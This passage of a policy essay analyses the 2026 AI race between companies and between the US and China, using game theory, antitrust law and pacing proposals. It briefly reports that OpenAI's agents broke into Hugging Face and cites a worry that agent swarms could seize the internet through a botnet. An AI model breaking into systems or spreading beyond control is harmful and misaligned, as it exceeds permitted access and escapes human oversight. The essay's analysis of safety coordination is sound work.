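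The companies' cash flow shows the cost more clearly. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the past year. We would see this drop if they were stuck in a trap, but we would also see it early in a very profitable investment, because a data center costs the most before it has earned anything.

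Google may do better by expanding in AI than by standing still, yet be worse off than if no company had expanded. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and Chittum reports that investors feared AI was hurting the business. If other companies' AI is taking Google's customers, Google loses them whether or not it builds AI of its own.

Suppliers have gained more clearly. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and the companies that sell it that equipment and energy will profit whether or not Google wins. Some rivals are also suppliers. Google sells its own AI chips, and Meta has been one of Anthropic's largest customers, although Meta is now trying to rely more on its own AI. A company that supplies a rival earns more from sales as that rival grows, even while losing ground to it.

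Investors who own shares in rival companies don't necessarily want a bigger race. The Straits Times mentions investors who expect to buy shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI when they go public. Someone with equal stakes in both cares about their combined value, not which one wins. In the growing-prize contest described earlier, such an investor would want both companies to spend less unless each unit of effort added more than one unit to the prize.

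Some investors seem to be pushing in that direction. Rising interest rates have made them care more about when profits will arrive, and Anthropic has been discussing how to balance new releases against profitability.

Discoveries spread between rivals too, but often only one side benefits. Zarkesh thinks Chinese developers have advanced faster by copying Anthropic's models through distillation, which leaves Anthropic with stronger competitors. Safety research may come closer to benefiting both sides, because a company that publishes a way to prevent accidents protects itself from its rivals' accidents as well as its own.

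None of this shows what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be worth in a smaller race. Without that comparison, neither the loss of customers to a competitor nor rapid growth in everyone's revenue settles the shared-gain claim.

### What the rivals do together

Some agreements between rivals make the race bigger. In November 2025 Microsoft, already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft and Anthropic compete to sell AI to businesses, and the deal helped both expand.

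This is literally cooperation to enlarge the race, but it is also an ordinary trade that each side had reason to make for its own profit. The stronger claim is that the leading developers have an understanding, spoken or not, that all of them should expand, but no such understanding has come to light. They wouldn't need one if the race is a shared-gain game, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would leave them all worse off.

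Lobbying is a more plausible example, because a company may be unwilling to pay alone for a campaign that also benefits its competitors. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. If the fund prevents limits on development that would otherwise have become law, its backers will have enlarged the race together.

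But not all the leading developers support that effort. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Companies can also want light regulation for narrower reasons than enlarging the race, such as avoiding a different set of rules in every state.

The joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against model copying protects the leaders' position, but it could enlarge or shrink the race.

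Other joint work aims at restraint. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Each learned something about how its rival's models behave and could find problems the other had missed. Neither agreed to slow down, so the exchange mainly helped build the kind of trust a later agreement might need.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI went further and published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies usually guard these numbers because they show how fast a company's models are improving. According to Faisal, OpenAI also proposed safety metrics that the whole industry could share. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

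This is among the best signs of tacit cooperation so far, and like Anthropic's delay, it points towards restraint. Each move may also serve the company that made it. Zarkesh notes that OpenAI might expect to do well under limits based on pretraining loss, and that this loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Publishing the loss could also speed up the race if rivals learn from it that they are nearly level, as in some of the models of shared knowledge described earlier.

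More cooperation of either kind could exist in private. Competitors who agreed on how much to build could be breaking antitrust law, so they would have reason to hide it. The same law discourages them from agreeing to build less. In his September essay, Amodei writes that some of the coordination that would help slow AI down is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

### Who started the race between the United States and China?

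In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), replied that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. He worries, much as Gwern does, that Americans trying to win a race with China may create it.

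People who think China's AI ambitions are independent can point to the plan its government published in July 2017 to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The United States didn't restrict China's access to advanced AI chips until October 2022, so the restrictions can't explain the plan. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has also said his company's goal is AGI.

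Lovely and Gwern have a reasonable reply. Many governments want to lead in AI, and a government can plan to build a strong industry without planning to build superintelligence before America does. Liang speaks for one company, and his goal may not be the state's.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In Richardson's equations, a country's armaments depend both on what it would build without reacting to its rival and on how strongly it reacts. The 2017 plan is evidence about the first, while Lovely and Gwern are mostly worried about the second. In the earlier example where two countries settled at 10 each, either would have built 5 without reacting to the other, so it is true both that each country had ambitions of its own and that their rivalry doubled the contest.

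The chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with less computing power, which should slow their progress, but also give China a reason to spend more on making its own chips. Chinese spending could therefore rise even as Chinese AI becomes less capable than it would have been without them. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The evidence that America responds to China is better, because Americans often say so. After DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Bessent cited China as his reason for ruling out a pause. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development but rejects stopping it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

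If Zarkesh is right about distillation, American companies are also helping to create the threat they cite. They build better models, Chinese developers learn from those models, and a stronger China then becomes a reason for America to go faster. Nobody has measured how strong this loop is. It would matter less if Chinese developers could have made most of the same progress on their own.

Like the rivalry between the companies, the rivalry between the US and China can benefit people on each side who want money or freedom from regulation. The known cooperation between the two governments aims at restraint. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

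Chinese budgets could help show how much of the race America created. If Chinese spending on AI jumped after the 2022 restrictions or after major American announcements, and spending on other favored technologies didn't, that would support Lovely and Gwern. A steady rise since 2017 would support the other side. China's huge investments in solar panels and electric cars give that side some weight, because they suggest its government doesn't need an American challenge to spend heavily on an industry.

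## What does this view of the race change for agreements and regulation?

If rivals enlarge a race for one another, each also has some power to shrink it. In the earlier example, two companies each add 60 cents to their spending for every dollar the other spends. If A decides to spend $1 billion less at any given level of B's spending, B cuts its spending in response, which leads A to cut further, and combined spending falls by $2.5 billion.

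Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race there too. If that is right, Anthropic would also slow its rivals by slowing down. People who say that one company's restraint achieves nothing assume instead that its rivals would spend the same anyway.

But rivals can also offset part of a company's restraint. Suppose each company spends 60 cents less for every extra dollar the other spends. When A tries to cut $1 billion, B sees an opening and expands, which leads A to cut further. A ends up spending about $1.6 billion less and B about $0.9 billion more, so the total falls by only about $0.6 billion. A company that hopes to slow the race by example needs to know whether its rivals would respond by spending less or more, and there is little evidence on this from the AI industry.

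The view also gives policymakers another option. Export controls on chips are mostly an attempt to change who is ahead, but a government could instead try to change how fast all the competitors go without changing their order. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares this to a yellow flag in Formula One, when all the drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake.

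Rivals might welcome such a rule. In the growing-prize contest described earlier, two rivals who both cut their effort from 50 to 10 still split the prize evenly, and each nets 45 instead of 25. Amodei hopes for something similar in AI. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

### Where the view can mislead

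Although companies produce the race together, responsibility for it can't be divided into shares that add up to the whole. In the first example of added spending, company B accounted for $30 billion of the $40 billion total, made up of its own $20 billion and the extra $10 billion it led A to spend. If A had the same effect on B, A also accounts for $30 billion. Together the two figures come to $60 billion, which is more than the total, so neither company can subtract its rival's share from its own.

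Companies also differ in what they do. OpenAI's agents, not Google's, broke into Hugging Face. Amodei thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. That is a sensible approach to safety but a poor way to decide who pays for the damage. He seems to agree, since Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting to divide responsibility for harm according to fault.

Calling competitors "collaborators" also risks making an agreement between them sound better than it is. Companies that agree to slow down might save money and keep their customers waiting, whether or not this makes anyone safer.

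The view can also lead people to ignore real conflicts of interest. American officials who fear what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence are worried about who wins, and a smaller race wouldn't remove that worry. Halliday's objection to Thompson applies here too, that both sides may benefit at home from a rivalry and still disagree about something that matters.

### Does it matter if people call it a race?

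Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of the race itself. Such talk can encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance even before anyone is racing, and it can help start a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers instead present AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

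The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with who benefits from the language of a race. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), it argued that large companies use the supposed race with China to resist regulation, including antitrust enforcement. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate and Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause both fit this account.

An obvious objection is that the rivalry is real. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and investors, and would still do so if journalists wrote about an "AI ecosystem" instead of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed, pointing out that the language of a race reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambition to lead.

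Race language is also less one-sided than it was, since many people used it in 2026 to argue for restraint. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Bessent and Gao both describe a race in which nobody can safely stop alone, but they disagree about whether the rivals could stop together. Renaming the race wouldn't settle that question, which is about payoffs and verification, though the experiments on labels suggest that a name may affect what rivals expect of each other.

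### The pacing proposals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow frontier model development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first leading company to do so explicitly. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

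A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior people at Google. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to set the pace of automated AI development.

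The AI workers wanted tools for slowing development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI took a similar position. Altman said the company had helped shape the statement's language, and OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

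Even so, the statement may have helped. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, two companies may both want to hold back but race because neither knows what the other wants. A public statement signed by people at both companies solves part of this problem, though most of the signers don't control a budget. Each company knows that the other has seen the statement, which wouldn't be true of the results of a private employee survey.

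Amodei went further on September 12 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

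- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors embedded in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

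Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favorably to the essay on the same day. Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access and said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering. Although agreeing with an essay is easy, these responses are some evidence against Tan's doubt that a limited disaster would slow a race, since the incident plainly alarmed the people running it.

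### What the companies have done since

President Trump first rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Then on September 29 he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

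| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

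None of these commitments limits speed. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitments could still make a later limit easier to check.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the earlier promise. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord, a joint commitment, let OpenAI retreat respectably from a stronger commitment of its own.

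Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. Its two-month training delay and OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses are the clearest acts of restraint or openness so far, and neither company was following an announced agreement.

In November Amodei proposed that the law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, California unveiled plans that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and the congresswoman Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act with a federal minimum standard.

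### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the direction of the company that is winning. From a smaller company's point of view, the problem is Amodei's hope of slowing down without losing commercial advantage.

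Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on its design. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million budget, so it would protect large companies. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier does the opposite, because the leaders have to slow down while everyone behind them can catch up. A limit that also stopped slower developers from closing the gap would be much harder to defend.

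The objection is especially strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July an open letter defended them as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic didn't sign and published its own position instead, according to Willison (2026). It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A limit on open models would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competition. But it might also be necessary if such models became dangerous, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

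Trump asked why company leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, they would want it because a rule that binds everyone leaves each company better off. But a company might also support a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its rivals more. Support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, and its position on particular bills is better evidence. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts, as Axios reported. OpenAI may have had other objections to those bills, but a company that wanted to escape the race would have some reason to support an audit that also applied to its rivals.

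Entrenchment would have some benefit if fewer rivals made the race safer, as some of the earlier models suggest. But it would also give a few companies more power over everyone else, which those models do not include.

### Would it help China?

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead in AI and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month, so the American lead lasts 16 months. In that time American companies make eight months' worth of progress, so the slowdown gives them eight extra months for safety work. By this reckoning, the extra time a country can gain by slowing down alone equals its lead, and Amodei's "extra year or two" would need a bigger lead.

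The answer changes if the rivals produce the race together. Suppose half of China's progress comes from learning from American models. If America slows to half speed, China slows to three-quarters speed, so the lead lasts 32 months and the slowdown gives America 16 extra months. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. People who blame distillation for China's progress have less reason to fear an American slowdown than they might think.

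Amodei answers the objection by arguing that America has other ways to restrain China, such as chip controls, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz endorses both answers. Amodei also supports three bills meant to help: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

These measures may reassure Americans while making an agreement with China harder. In September TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". Chinese officials might understandably think so, because Amodei's plan has the democracies coordinate first and keep their export controls, so the leader slows down a little while making it harder for the laggard to catch up. In the bargain Stafford and Trager modeled, the leader gave the laggard useful technology in return for staying behind.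 Amodei's plan offers China mainly a lower risk of disaster, which would be enough only if Chinese leaders thought that risk was high.

The two governments are at least talking. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

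In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Voice of America (2026) reported Bessent's claim that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The two sides could use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous kind of model, but nothing announced so far, including the hotline, limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other.

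### When slowing down together is against the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

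Joint safety tests would probably fall into the second group. A joint pause is harder to defend. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, would link pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the version Felstead discusses, a company whose model fails a safety test notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing that type of model until they have reduced the risk. Such a pause may be the most useful thing rivals could do for safety, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is close to the center of what the Sherman Act forbids.

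Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and held that this was a question for Congress. The case for pacing AI also rests on the claim that competition is dangerous.

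Speeding up doesn't raise this difficulty. If A expands because B has expanded, and B expands again because A did, neither has agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors' parallel behavior isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy without further evidence of an agreement. So rivals may break the law if they agree to shrink a race, but they can keep enlarging it through independent decisions, even if all of them would prefer it smaller.

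A company can also legally decide on its own to hold back. Felstead's example is OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting presumably needs the other company's consent, which could make the arrangement an agreement between competitors.

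A lawsuit is now testing when an agreement to slow down is illegal. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made their customers' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents.

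Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow government waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI's work with the other two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If a court accepts that argument, a company that openly asks for permission will be worse off than one that says nothing, which would discourage the openness that a slowdown needs.

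The plaintiffs may be right that customers would lose something from a slower race. They are among the outsiders whom most models of the race leave out, and their interests differ from those of people who would bear the risks without using the product. (Many people are in both groups.)

Legal scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to make room for safety agreements. Felstead discusses four:

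- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research ventures gentler treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. An exception could allow temporary, reviewable restrictions in response to a specific danger.
- Congress could copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
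- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

The third might be easier than it looks. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal and later became the commission's chair, is now a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

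Most of these proposals would make it easier to share information than to agree on a limit. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information. Felstead's first proposal goes furthest, because it would let the companies restrict output together.

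Opposition to any exemption is strong. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, since they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A speed limit set by law would not need an exemption, because companies that obey it haven't agreed on anything with each other. It would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

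### Which remedy fits which game?

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that was sure its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. If each company would slow down once it was sure the other would too, they are in a stag hunt, and the remedy is verification.

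In the stag hunt from the beginning, A gets 4 if both companies hold, 3 if it expands alone, 1 if both expand and 0 if it holds alone. Now suppose that an evaluator has a probability v of catching B's expansion in time for A to expand as well, which would give A 1 instead of 0. If p is the chance that B holds, holding is worth 4p + (1 − p)v to A and expanding is still worth 1 + 2p. So A should hold if

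p > (1 − v)/(2 − v).

If an evaluator catches half of all violations, A needs to be only 33% sure that B will comply, instead of 50%. If the evaluator catches 90%, A needs to be only 9% sure. Embedded evaluators could be good at catching violations because they see what a company is training before it releases anything. But B's evaluator helps A only if A learns the result. An auditor who reports only to a company's own board may make that company safer without reassuring anyone else.

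In the prisoner's dilemma, if A has proof that B is holding, A learns only that it can get 5 by expanding instead of 3 by holding. A penalty for expanding has to be more than 2 to change A's choice. If the authorities catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 4.

A penalty that is too small can change the companies' incentives without stopping the race. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company that expands alone gets 3.5, still more than the 3 it gets if both hold. If both expand, each gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 for holding alone. This turns the game into Chicken, where the more reckless company wins by expanding and paying the fine while the other does best to hold.

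Companies may be able to punish each other without a government. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that breaks away will soon face a rival at full speed, which is enough to deter it if the rival finds out quickly. Otherwise someone else has to enforce the agreement, and a court is unlikely to enforce a private contract that breaks the Sherman Act. The White House accord is voluntary, so it too would be a weak remedy for a prisoner's dilemma.

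Neither assurance nor an agreement protects outsiders in the shared-gain game. The companies do better when both expand, so if they negotiate freely they will agree to expand. A regulator has to act for the outsiders, who lose 6. Charging each company 3 for expanding would match the outsiders' total loss and stop both companies, because each gains only 2 by expanding, whatever the other does.

| Game | Each gets if both hold | Each gets if both expand | Penalty that makes holding best whatever the rival does | Would the companies want it? |
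|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | More than 1 | Yes, but verification may be enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | More than 2 | Yes, if it binds both |
| Shared gain | 2 | 3 | More than 2 | No |

Charging companies for risk in advance is more reliable than charging them after a disaster. A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone. This is a reason to combine liability with safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong, as Amodei and Mowshowitz both recommend.

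A large enough penalty works in all three games, so a government that doesn't know which game companies are in might prefer to regulate. But mistakes would be serious, because the regulator could block progress that would have done more good than harm, or set rules that mainly keep out new companies. The regulator also has to detect violations, so it still needs evaluators.

No court or other authority can penalize the United States or China for breaking an agreement with the other. Each can only threaten to race if the other does, or to tighten trade restrictions, so an agreement has to be one that each would want to keep as long as the other did. An American law could still help bring one about, because the evaluators it placed inside American companies could also give China evidence that those companies were keeping to a limit. China would need to offer similar evidence, and each government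 would have to let the other learn more about its most valuable technology than either now seems willing to allow.
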